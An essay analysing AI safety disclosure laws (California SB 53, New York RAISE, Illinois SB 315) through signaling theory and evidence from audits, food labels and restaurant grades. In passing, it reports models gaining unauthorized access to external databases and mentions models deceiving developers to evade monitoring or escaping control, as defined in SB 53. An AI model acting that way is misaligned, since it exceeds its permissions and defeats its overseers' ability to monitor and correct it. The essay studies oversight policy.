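The revocation made reporting voluntary, so officials could have learned something about a developer from whether it kept sending its red-team results. Outsiders, including researchers who study signaling, could not see who had been reporting or who quit, because the reports were confidential. A developer might have announced that it was still reporting, but readers would have had trouble checking the claim unless the department confirmed it.

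Voluntary federal testing is slightly more visible. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. Outsiders could therefore learn something from the two companies' decision to accept testing, but they could not see what the testers found.

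On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities. The order itself does not define which models it covers. Joining could distinguish careful developers from careless ones, but customers and the public can see the difference only if someone publishes which developers join and which refuse.

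### California

California requires developers to address the public directly. The California Legislature justified this in the findings at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It wrote that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is covered. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million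 in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the safety duties fall on large developers.

The silent companies in the earlier surveys are covered only if they meet these criteria. This can be hard for outsiders to check, since private companies need not publish their revenue and many developers keep their training compute secret. The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

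A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A framework can therefore comply without addressing privacy, discrimination or political persuasion.

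The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's own use of its models. The statute requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but does not prescribe an approach. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

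Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must contain only seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns safety testing, so a company like Alder could meet this duty and still have its whole safety report count as voluntary. A large developer such as Birch must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

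Two further kinds of information go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and not to the public. Large developers send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but it will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers will learn more about the industry than about any one developer.

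The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The only other incidents covered are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, mentions models that have gained unauthorized access to external databases. A developer might not have to report such access if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer. The report argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

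Disclosure does not depend entirely on the developer's willingness to report, because employees responsible for managing these risks may take evidence of a specific and substantial danger, or of a violation, to the state attorney general. The developer may not retaliate against them, and their reports are exempt from the public records law.

A developer may redact the public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

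SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition covers voluntary statements as well as compulsory documents, so a safety claim in a developer's blog post is no longer quite cheap talk.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties resemble California's, but developers have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident, and the state is setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

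Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 7, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the law's core duties closely track those in California and New York. Its thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million are the same as California's. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework requirement takes effect a year later.

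From January 1, 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

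The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state also receives the redacted copy.

This audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. If the framework includes three kinds of test, the auditor can establish whether the developer ran them. A developer that commits to very little can do very little and pass. Even so, readers will have an independent assessment of whether a company kept its commitments, which they have mostly lacked until now.

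Illinois may also make it easier to see who the law covers. From January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state that lists its identity, offices and, if it is privately held, main owners. Under the Illinois General Assembly's earlier engrossed bill, the state's emergency management agency would publish a list of developers that had filed.

### The choices that remain

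Suppose Birch wants to publish as little as California allows with its next model. It lists the seven basic items and says its staff tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks unsupervised or escape control. It adds that the model stayed below Birch's thresholds on all three, that no outside evaluator took part, and that managers reviewed the results before launch. This could fit on one page. The statute sets no minimum length and does not define "summary", so the page would probably comply, as long as every statement on it is true and Birch's framework promised nothing more. *Trust but Verify* treats the right level of detail in frameworks as a question California has yet to settle.

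Scores, testing hours and the attacks that got past Birch's safeguards would all go beyond what the laws require. SB 53 and the Illinois law encourage developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their transparency reports, but explicitly do not require it.

Developers have similar freedom in setting thresholds. One could apply its strictest safeguards once a model gives a novice any meaningful help toward a biological weapon, and another only once the model can guide a novice through every step. The same test result could then cross the first developer's threshold but not the second's, and both could truthfully report that they had followed their frameworks. A reader who sees only "below threshold" has to look up the threshold, and the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks may make it impossible to determine.

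Outside testing of the model itself also remains mostly voluntary. California requires a large developer to publish the extent to which outsiders were involved, but the developer can comply by truthfully reporting that none were. Article 55 of the EU Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders carry it out. So readers can learn something about a developer from whether it brings in outside testers and how much time and access it gives them. They can learn more if the testers are free to publish what they find.

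Developers now have less freedom over timing than Google had when it published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks after the launch. In California, a large developer must publish its report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means giving third parties access for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and that exception would be hard to claim for a public launch. Whether a new model counts as a frontier model now depends on the amount of computing used to train it, whereas OpenAI decided for itself how to classify GPT-4.1. Developers keep some discretion over updates to older models, because each developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to need a report.

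A developer can still choose to publish before launch, early enough for outside researchers to object. It can also tell the public about a powerful model it uses internally but has not released. The only information California requires about such models is a general description in the framework and the confidential summaries, so the public may know nothing about a particular model until the company decides to sell it.

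The table shows these dimensions under the EU Act and the state laws. The last column contains a careful developer's best remaining chances to distinguish itself.

| Dimension | Fixed by law and public | Reported confidentially | Left to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a document | States: framework, and a report with each new frontier model. EU: summary of training content | EU: technical documentation, on request | Any public safety report in the EU, or from a developer below the states' thresholds |
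| Detail | The topics that a document must address | EU: prescribed contents of the technical documentation | Length, methods and the evidence behind each summary |
| Thresholds | States: a description of how the developer sets and assesses them | Nothing specific | Where they lie and how precisely the developer states them |
| Outside testing | California and Illinois: how far outsiders took part. Illinois from 2028: a redacted compliance audit | Illinois: unredacted documents, for the auditor only | Whether outsiders test the model, for how long, and whether they may publish |
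| Internal models | California and Illinois: the general approach to risks from internal use | California and Illinois: regular summaries of risk assessments | Public information about a particular unreleased model |
| Timing | California and Illinois: report by the day of deployment, changed framework within 30 days | Incidents: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, "without undue delay" in the EU | Publication before launch |
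| Raw results | None | EU: evaluation results, on request | Full scores, test materials and failed safeguards |

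## What a mandate erases and what it adds

There is a good case for regretting that large developers can no longer choose whether to publish. Few people can evaluate a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but almost anyone can notice that one company published its results and another did not. A compulsory report can't restore what that choice revealed, because a company that merely tolerates scrutiny can claim to welcome it in the same words as a company that does.

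Accounting researchers make the same case against compulsory audits, in which an outside accountant checks a company's financial statements. In *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy institute (ISCA), Clive Lennox argues that a lender may trust a company more if it volunteers for an audit, and loses that clue if the law requires every company to have one.

Lennox also gives the main argument on the other side. Banks and prospective shareholders rely on audited accounts but usually don't pay for the audit, so companies may buy fewer audits than would be best for society if the choice is theirs. He finds this compelling, though he thinks it doesn't hold where few people benefit without paying.

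The two arguments are compatible, since a mandate can destroy one kind of information while it creates another. Comparing them requires a common scale.

### What the choice reveals

Suppose 40 of 100 developers are careful. Without a law, 80% of the careful developers and 20% of the careless ones publish a safety report, so 32 careful and 12 careless developers publish. The chance that a publisher is careful is 32 in 44, or about 73%. Of the 56 developers that don't publish, 8 are careful, or about 14%. If a law then requires every developer to publish and all of them comply, a reader who looks only at who published can again give each developer only a 40% chance of being careful.

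Information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a reader puts the chance that a developer is careful at *p*, the reader's uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This equals 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the reader is certain. At 40% it is 0.97. Once the reader sees who published, it falls to 0.85 for a developer that published and 0.59 for one that stayed silent, an average of 0.70 across the 44 that published and the 56 that didn't. Seeing each developer's choice therefore reduced the reader's uncertainty by about 0.27 bits, a little over a quarter, and the mandate eliminates all of that information.

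### What the reports add

The analysis so far has assumed that nobody reads the reports. Now suppose that a reader who studies one classifies its developer as careful or careless, correctly with probability *q*. Assume that *q* is the same for careful and careless developers, and that among developers of the same type, those that would have disclosed voluntarily are no easier to classify than the others.

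Let *q* be 75%. Under the mandate, 30 of the 40 careful developers look careful, and so do 15 of the 60 careless ones. A developer that looks careful therefore has a 67% chance (30 in 45) of being careful, and one that looks careless has an 18% chance (10 in 55). The reports provide 0.18 bits of information per developer.

Without the mandate, the reader has only 44 reports but also knows which developers volunteered them. A developer whose report looks careful has an 89% chance (24 in 27) of being careful. If the report looks careless, the chance is 47% (8 in 17). For developers that publish nothing, it remains 14%. Together, the reports and the choice to publish give the reader 0.33 bits of information, so at this accuracy the reader is better off without the law.

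For any *q*, the mandate is worth

*H*(0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*)) − *H*(*q*),

and the voluntary regime is worth

0.27 + 0.44 × [*H*(0.73*q* + 0.27(1 − *q*)) − *H*(*q*)].

The 0.44 is the share of developers that have published anything (44 of 100). Bits are hard for an official to use when deciding which companies to inspect, so the table also shows how many of the 100 developers a reader would classify correctly by making the best guess about each.

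| Accuracy of a report | Bits, voluntary | Bits, mandate | Right guesses, voluntary | Right guesses, mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.27 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 81 | 75 |
| 87% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 86 | 87 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 88 | 90 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.97 | 92 | 100 |

The two regimes are equally informative when mandated reports are about 87% accurate, measured in bits, or about 86% accurate, measured by right guesses. The second figure comes from what a reader can infer without a law: assuming that all 56 silent developers are careless is right for 48 of them, or about 86%. The law replaces their silence with 56 new reports, so the reader makes more right guesses only if more than 48 of those reports are right.

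Some of the assumptions are doubtful. Developers usually know how a report will look before they decide whether to publish it. If they hold back the unflattering ones, every voluntary report looks good and readers learn little from it, while a mandate makes developers publish the ones they held back. But a developer that never wanted to publish may write the least informative report the law allows. The mandate's value depends on the 56 new reports, and this would be one of them, so good reports from the volunteers would not make up for it.

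The starting figures matter even more. If 60% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones would publish by choice, readers learn only 0.03 bits from that choice, and they learn more under the mandate once reports are right about 64% of the time. If reports are right only 55% of the time, readers learn little under either regime (0.03 bits without the law and 0.01 with it).

### When Britain made audits optional

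This is hard to test on real companies, because under a mandate nobody can see which would have disclosed voluntarily. Britain made a test possible by lifting a mandate.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, studied private companies that had to have an audit until a change in the exemption rules gave them a choice. In 2004, the first year they could opt out, 3,440 of 5,139 small companies (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it, according to Lennox's article for ISCA.

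Comparing the ratings of these two groups would mix the effect of having an audit with the effect of choosing one. A credit rater has less reason to trust unaudited accounts, whatever it infers from a company's decision to drop the audit. Lennox and Pittman therefore concentrated on the companies that kept the audit. Auditors had checked these companies' accounts in both years, but in 2004 the companies had chosen the audit. If their ratings rose for no other reason, the raters must have treated that choice as a good sign.

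Their ratings rose, and the result held after adjustments for the economy and for changes in each company's size and performance. The adjustments were necessary because credit scores also rose on average for larger private companies, which still had to be audited. A growing economy therefore probably explains part of the raw improvement.

The companies that dropped the audit were downgraded. The downgrades are harder to interpret, because these companies both revealed that they didn't want an audit and lost the assurance it gave. If ratings behaved like the probabilities in the example, and only the signal mattered, the average downgrade would be about twice the average upgrade, since two companies kept the audit for each one that dropped it.

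Audit fees suggest that the two groups already differed under the mandate. In 2003, the last compulsory year, companies that would later drop the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, against £5,680 for those that would keep it. The difference remained after adjustments for company size and audit firm. Lennox concludes that the companies that later dropped the audit were trying to spend as little as possible. A lender who knew the fees could have guessed which companies wanted an audit, so the mandate only partly hid the difference between the groups.

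This is good evidence that a mandate can hide a signal that people would use, but it does not show that lenders were better off after the change. They learned which companies wanted an audit but no longer had audited accounts from a third of the sample. Companies without audits tended to report higher profits in less cautious accounts, which suggests that the missing audits had been useful to lenders. The study also measures what credit raters believed, and they could have been wrong about which companies were good risks.

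Kausar, Shroff and White (2018), in *Real effects of the audit choice*, studied companies after lenders and investors could see whether they had chosen to be audited. Those that chose an audit borrowed more, invested more and performed better, and their investment followed their opportunities more closely. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance and weaker for those with other ways of overcoming lenders' doubts. We would expect this pattern if the choice informed lenders, because a company that its bank already trusts has little to gain from a signal.

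### Who volunteers, and what a resignation reveals

*The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013) found that British companies were more likely to buy a voluntary audit if they were riskier, wanted to raise capital, or had more conflict between the interests of managers and those of owners or lenders. Companies that had wanted more from their audits under the mandate were also more likely to buy one, which fits the pattern in the fees.

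Visible risk could explain why riskier companies buy more audits and still earn upgrades for it. A credit rater can see much of a company's risk in its debts and profits, and an audit may persuade the rater that the company isn't hiding more. Similarly, an AI developer that volunteers for outside testing may be working on the most dangerous models and have the most to prove. Its choice would be evidence that it is careful given the risks it is taking, but not that its models are the safest.

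Sweden provides evidence on whether compulsory audits reduce wrongdoing. It required every limited company to have an audit until the end of 2010. Since 2011, a company has needed one only if it exceeds at least two of three limits for two years running: revenue of 3 million kronor (about €270,000), assets of 1.5 million kronor, and three employees.

In *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?*, Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues (2026) examined more than 6,000 very small Swedish companies that had gone bankrupt. They chose bankrupt companies because the trustee who winds up a small company is usually the person who discovers any fraud. They then checked crime records for board members suspected or convicted of accounting fraud, tax fraud or related offenses. Audits did not clearly reduce any of these, even though Swedish auditors must report suspected crimes.

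Auditor resignations were more revealing. Companies whose auditor resigned were more likely to have committed accounting fraud, and this link appeared to be stronger when audits were voluntary. It was also stronger in smaller cities, where auditors may know more about local business owners. Resignations were not a reliable sign of tax fraud or the other offenses. One possible reason a mandate did not help is that a dishonest owner who must hire an auditor can look for a lax one.

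The study covers only failed companies, and its main outcome includes unproven suspicions. Compulsory audits might also have benefits that the study did not measure. Alexeyeva and colleagues cite research from Norway in which companies that opted out of audits followed tax and accounting rules less closely than audited ones, and they suggest that better tax collection could justify a mandate. Still, the Swedish evidence counts against assuming that a mandate will improve a company's conduct just because it forces the company to accept outside scrutiny.

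### What unlabeled salad dressings were hiding

Food labels are a better argument for mandatory disclosure. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made previously optional nutrition labels mandatory for most packaged food in the United States. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner records for salad dressing before and after the change.

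Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not. This pattern fits the unraveling argument, at least for the dressings lowest in fat. A shopper could have guessed from the missing label alone that an unlabeled dressing was high in fat. If there had been nothing more to learn about the unlabeled dressings, mandatory labels would have added no information.

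But the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content. Mathios found that sales of the fattest ones fell significantly once they all had to carry labels. Without labels, shoppers could not tell moderately fatty dressings from very fatty ones, and they changed what they bought when they could. Low-fat brands no longer stood out by having labels, but shoppers could still read the fat content on the bottle, so it is hard to see what information the mandate destroyed.

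The example with careful and careless developers leaves out this kind of gain because it has only two types. Suppose that 10 of the 48 silent careless developers are reckless and that no reckless developer publishes by choice. Silence then raises a reader's estimate that a developer is reckless from 10% to only 18%. To find the reckless ones, a reader needs information that distinguishes silent developers from one another, which a compulsory report might provide.

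Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, say that mandatory labels may at first affect what manufacturers make more than what consumers choose. A company that dislikes the number it has to print can change the recipe. The calculations above leave out this benefit because they treat each developer's type as fixed.

### Restaurant grades, with and without compulsion

Los Angeles County tried mandatory and voluntary disclosure at almost the same time. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and the county passed an ordinance within a month. From January 16, 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card showing an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, or a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

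Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the ordinance. Restaurants had to display the card in cities that adopted it. In the other cities, inspectors did the same inspections and issued the same cards, but each restaurant could choose whether to put its card in the window.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Compared with the period before the cards, inspection scores rose by 4.40 points where posting was mandatory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. The difference of about one point was statistically significant only at the 90% level and was small compared with the gains under either rule.

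The difference between mandatory and voluntary posting was clearer in revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales did not respond to changes in its hygiene. With mandatory posting, sales rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and by 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. With voluntary posting, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and restaurants with worse grades did not differ significantly from them, so customers did not punish a bad grade that the restaurant could hide.

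Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think posting was compulsory everywhere. A diner who saw no card could assume that the inspector had not come yet, so a missing card was as hard to interpret as silence is in Dye's model. The mandate helped by making a missing card suspicious.

Restaurants in the voluntary cities may have cleaned up in anticipation of a mandate, so the small gap in inspection scores doesn't necessarily mean that compulsion hardly matters once a credible grade exists. These restaurants could see that a mandate was probably coming, and by the end of 1998 about 80% of the restaurants in the sample were in cities that had adopted one. Jin and Leslie do not treat the result as strong evidence for or against unraveling, and that seems right.

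Later evidence has undermined their best-known estimate, that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% with mandatory posting and 13% with voluntary posting. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to more than twenty and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. As the outbreak subsided, admissions fell in Los Angeles and also in neighboring counties. The original method produced nearly the same "effect" in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

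In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California. But they report that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak was regional, so those counties are the better comparison, and the claim that the cards reduced hospital admissions now has little support. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

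The scores may overstate the improvement. After the cards came in, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking a violation or two to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A. They also found fewer structural faults, such as poor ventilation, which are harder for an inspector to ignore, so some of the improvement was probably real. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, so an A did less to distinguish a restaurant from its competitors.

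Voluntary grades can also fail because the best restaurants choose not to disclose them. *Incomplete Disclosure* describes a voluntary grading system in which the better A restaurants tended not to disclose, while weaker A restaurants and better B restaurants did. It attributes this to countersignaling, in which the best restaurants stay silent to show that they don't need the grade. A customer who took silence as a bad sign would therefore have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants.

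### How far this carries over to AI developers

The British study involved thousands of small companies that lenders knew fairly little about. AI safety disclosure involves perhaps a dozen companies that journalists, officials and former employees watch constantly. The more a reader already knows about a company, the less the reader learns from its decision to publish. In the example, if the reader starts out 90% sure that a developer is careful, the choice conveys about 0.10 bits rather than 0.27. A report that is right 75% of the time also conveys less, 0.07 bits rather than 0.18.

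With so few companies, it is also hard to tell what the signal means. The 80% and 20% rates in the example are invented, and twelve published frameworks are too few to estimate the real rates precisely. The record from before the laws suggests that the real rates were closer together. If so, the mandate to publish a framework erased little information.

The audit studies apply more directly to outside checks. Once Illinois starts requiring compliance audits in 2028, outsiders will find it harder to tell which large developers would have chosen to be audited anyway. If the British pattern holds, some information will be lost. But readers will also get audit summaries from companies that would otherwise never have hired an auditor.

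What the mandates add depends on the accuracy of the reports, and here the comparison with food and restaurants is much less encouraging. A gram of fat is the same in every bottle. Los Angeles inspectors visited every restaurant, whether or not it wanted to post the result, and deducted a fixed number of points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so someone reading two reports may not be able to tell whether the models behave differently or the companies measured different things.

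Before Los Angeles introduced hygiene grade cards, restaurants could have posted their inspection results in the window, but apparently they didn't. Jin and Leslie think a standard format may have been missing, since having one appeared to encourage disclosure even where posting was voluntary. If they are right, common tests and a common reporting format could help readers of AI reports more than a further obligation to publish. This is an inference from restaurants, however, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon is much harder to standardize than a hygiene inspection.

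Nobody knows how often a reader can tell a careful developer from a careless one by reading its report, because there is no agreed record of which developers were careful. The frameworks are vague and the scorecards disagree, so anything near 87% is implausible. But if voluntary publication separated developers as weakly as it seems to have done, a mandate could be worthwhile if readers judged correctly about two-thirds of the time. It is doubtful that a one-page summary of the kind California appears to allow could achieve even that. Some of the more detailed material goes only to officials, as it did under the revoked federal order of 2023, so a regulator may gain from a mandate even when the public does not.

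Restaurant grades and food labels also differ from AI safety reports in who bears the harm. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade is risking his own stomach, and people who buy salad dressing eat most of the fat in it themselves. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never been its developer's customers, so customers have less reason to punish a poor safety report. Golan and colleagues say that mandatory food labels are usually better at filling gaps in information than at reducing harm to third parties. A safety report may not have much effect on the company until a regulator, an insurer or a worried employee acts on it.

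The same fact weakens the case for voluntary disclosure. Lennox's first argument for optional audits was that compulsion is unnecessary when few outsiders benefit from them without paying. But almost everyone who would benefit from knowing how a developer handles catastrophic risk is an outsider who pays nothing for the report, so a developer that considers only its own costs and sales will probably publish too little.

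The salad dressing example suggests that the largest gain from a mandate would come from companies that have published nothing, since readers can't tell which of them are merely untidy and which are reckless. The mandate would have to cover those companies to achieve that gain, and some may fall below the state laws' thresholds.

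## Why a legal minimum can make further disclosure informative

When a law requires every developer to publish a safety report, each one can still publish more than the minimum or invite outside testers. If careful developers do this and careless ones stop at the legal minimum, readers can tell them apart again. A small change to Spence's schooling example shows when this happens.

### Raising the bar for everyone

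Let *d* be the amount a developer discloses, including both written results and outside tests. Each unit of disclosure costs a careless developer 1 and a careful developer 1/2. A developer gets 1 from readers' business and goodwill if they believe it is careless, and 2 if they believe it is careful.

These are the costs and rewards in Spence's example, so without a law the careful developer can stand out by disclosing 1, the level at which a careless one no longer gains by imitating it. After the cost of disclosure, the careful developer is left with 1.5. Readers could insist on more than 1, but they have no good reason to, because a careless developer would lose by disclosing more than that even if it fooled everyone.

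Now suppose the law requires everyone to disclose at least *m*. A careless developer that stops there is left with 1 − *m*. Imitating a careful developer that discloses *d* brings it 2 − *d*, so imitation doesn't pay as long as

2 − *d* ≤ 1 − *m*, or *d* ≥ *m* + 1.

The careful developer therefore moves up to *m* + 1. It ends up with 2 − (*m* + 1)/2, which is 0.5 more than the 1 − *m*/2 it would get by stopping at the minimum, however high that minimum is.

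The careful developer has to increase its disclosure by the full legal minimum, *m*, because a careless developer must now disclose the first *m* units whether or not it imitates the careful one. Only the units above *m* can deter imitation. If *m* is 1, a report that used to prove care becomes the least that anyone can legally publish, and readers who haven't noticed the change will trust careless companies.

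Readers who do notice know exactly as much about which developers are careful as they did before the law, apart from what they learn from the compulsory reports. The law costs each careless developer *m* and each careful one *m*/2.

The size of the extra step assumes that every unit of disclosure costs the same. If each unit costs more than the last, the step shrinks. With costs of *d*² for a careless developer and half that for a careful one, a minimum of 1 raises the careful developer's disclosure only to about 1.41. The step can also grow if the law has already made a careless developer hire testers and lawyers. A longer report may then cost it very little, and a careful developer may have to do something quite different to stand out, such as giving outsiders access.

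A strict law can also make developers leave. Suppose any developer can withdraw and get a payoff of 0. If the legal minimum is above 1, a careless developer would rather leave than stay and be known as careless. If the minimum is above 2, it would leave even if it could pass for careful, so staying proves that a developer is careful. An AI developer is more likely to withdraw a model from one country, or keep a training run below a legal threshold, than to close down.

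### When there is nothing more to disclose

This all assumes there is enough room above the minimum. Suppose nobody can disclose more than *D*. The careful developer can then reach *m* + 1 only if *m* is no higher than *D* − 1. If *m* is higher, even the most that a careful developer can disclose is worth copying for a careless one.

The signal then fades gradually. Suppose that half of developers are careful, that the ceiling is 1.5, and that readers who can't tell developers apart value them at the group's average. With a minimum of 0.7, a careless developer gets 0.3 by stopping there. It would get 0.5 by going to the ceiling if everyone believed it was careful, so some careless developers imitate the careful ones. As they do, readers trust developers at the ceiling less, until imitation also yields only 0.3. At that point, a quarter of the careless developers are at the ceiling, and a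 developer there has an 80% chance of being careful.

| Legal minimum (ceiling 1.5) | Careless developers disclose | Careful developers disclose | Chance that a developer at the higher level is careful | Net gain, careless | Net gain, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 (a quarter disclose 1.5) | 1.5 | 80% | 0.3 | 1.05 |
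| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, the chance in the fourth column equals the distance between the minimum and the ceiling whenever that distance is between 0.5 and 1. If the distance is less than 0.5, everyone may disclose up to the ceiling or everyone may disclose only the minimum, and in either case a reader learns nothing about type.

Security and trade secrets both limit how much AI developers will disclose. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do the same, so even a careful developer will leave it out. A developer may also be willing to show a regulator how it trained a model but unwilling to show its rivals, so the most it will disclose to the public can be much less than to a regulator.

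Developers can still disclose more than the law requires, since no current law makes them publish raw scores, failed safeguards or tests by outsiders. But extra disclosure can set a developer apart only up to the level of quality readers can recognize. If they can't tell a thorough 200-page report from a padded one, a developer gains nothing by writing the thorough one.

A developer can get around some of these limits by giving outside testers the sensitive material and letting them publish a conclusion. Readers then learn that a competent outsider examined the material and what the outsider concluded, without seeing the material themselves. This suggests that the most useful signals above a legal minimum will come from giving outside testers access rather than from publishing longer disclosures.

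A legislature might also deliberately set the minimum at the ceiling, by requiring developers to publish everything that is safe to publish. If nearly everything is safe to publish, readers have the facts and hardly need the signal. The worrying case is when little is safe to publish and the law requires almost all of it, because readers then have few facts and can't learn much from who discloses more.

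### Testing the idea on schools

Governments have raised the minimum amount of schooling many times, so schooling offers a test of whether people already above a minimum go further when it rises. IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?* sets out two rival predictions. If schooling makes people more productive, which economists call the human capital view, a higher leaving age changes only the decisions of students who would have left earlier. If schooling is a signal, more productive students will also stay longer, to distinguish themselves from those the law keeps in school. For example, when students who would have left at 15 must stay until 16, those who would have left at 16 have a reason to stay until 17.

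The best-known evidence that a legal minimum can change the behavior of people it does not bind comes from compulsory school attendance laws in US states. Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, found that these laws increased enrollment in age groups they did not directly affect. They concluded that this contradicts the human capital view and fits the view that schooling sorts people by ability.

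Other mechanisms can produce the same result. A student who has to stay until 16 may decide to finish because a diploma is now only a year or two away, without considering which other students have stayed. *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?* found that more recent increases in the leaving age above 16 had a small but significant effect on both school completion and college attendance, although many of the laws had exceptions or weak enforcement. Attending college goes well beyond what any of these laws required, but the extra college students could be the same ones the law had kept in school.

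Timing is also a problem, because governments may raise the minimum when students are already staying in school longer. According to IZA World of Labor, the Nordic countries often did this. In those cases, enrollment above the minimum would have risen even without the law.

Britain was a promising place to look for this ripple effect because one reform there affected so many students at once. In 1972 England and Wales raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16. According to IZA World of Labor, close to 25% of students had been leaving at 15, and fewer than 5% did so immediately afterward. Staying until 16 therefore set students apart much less than before. If those who had chosen to stay until 16 did so to stand out, many of them should now have stayed longer.

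Chevalier, Harmon and colleagues (2004), in *Does Education Raise Productivity, or Just Reflect it?*, used the 1970s change in the school leaving age to test for this effect. They first ran several existing tests, which didn't support the signaling view, but they had severe reservations about those tests. Their own leaving-age test didn't support it either, and the British data strongly favored the human capital explanation.

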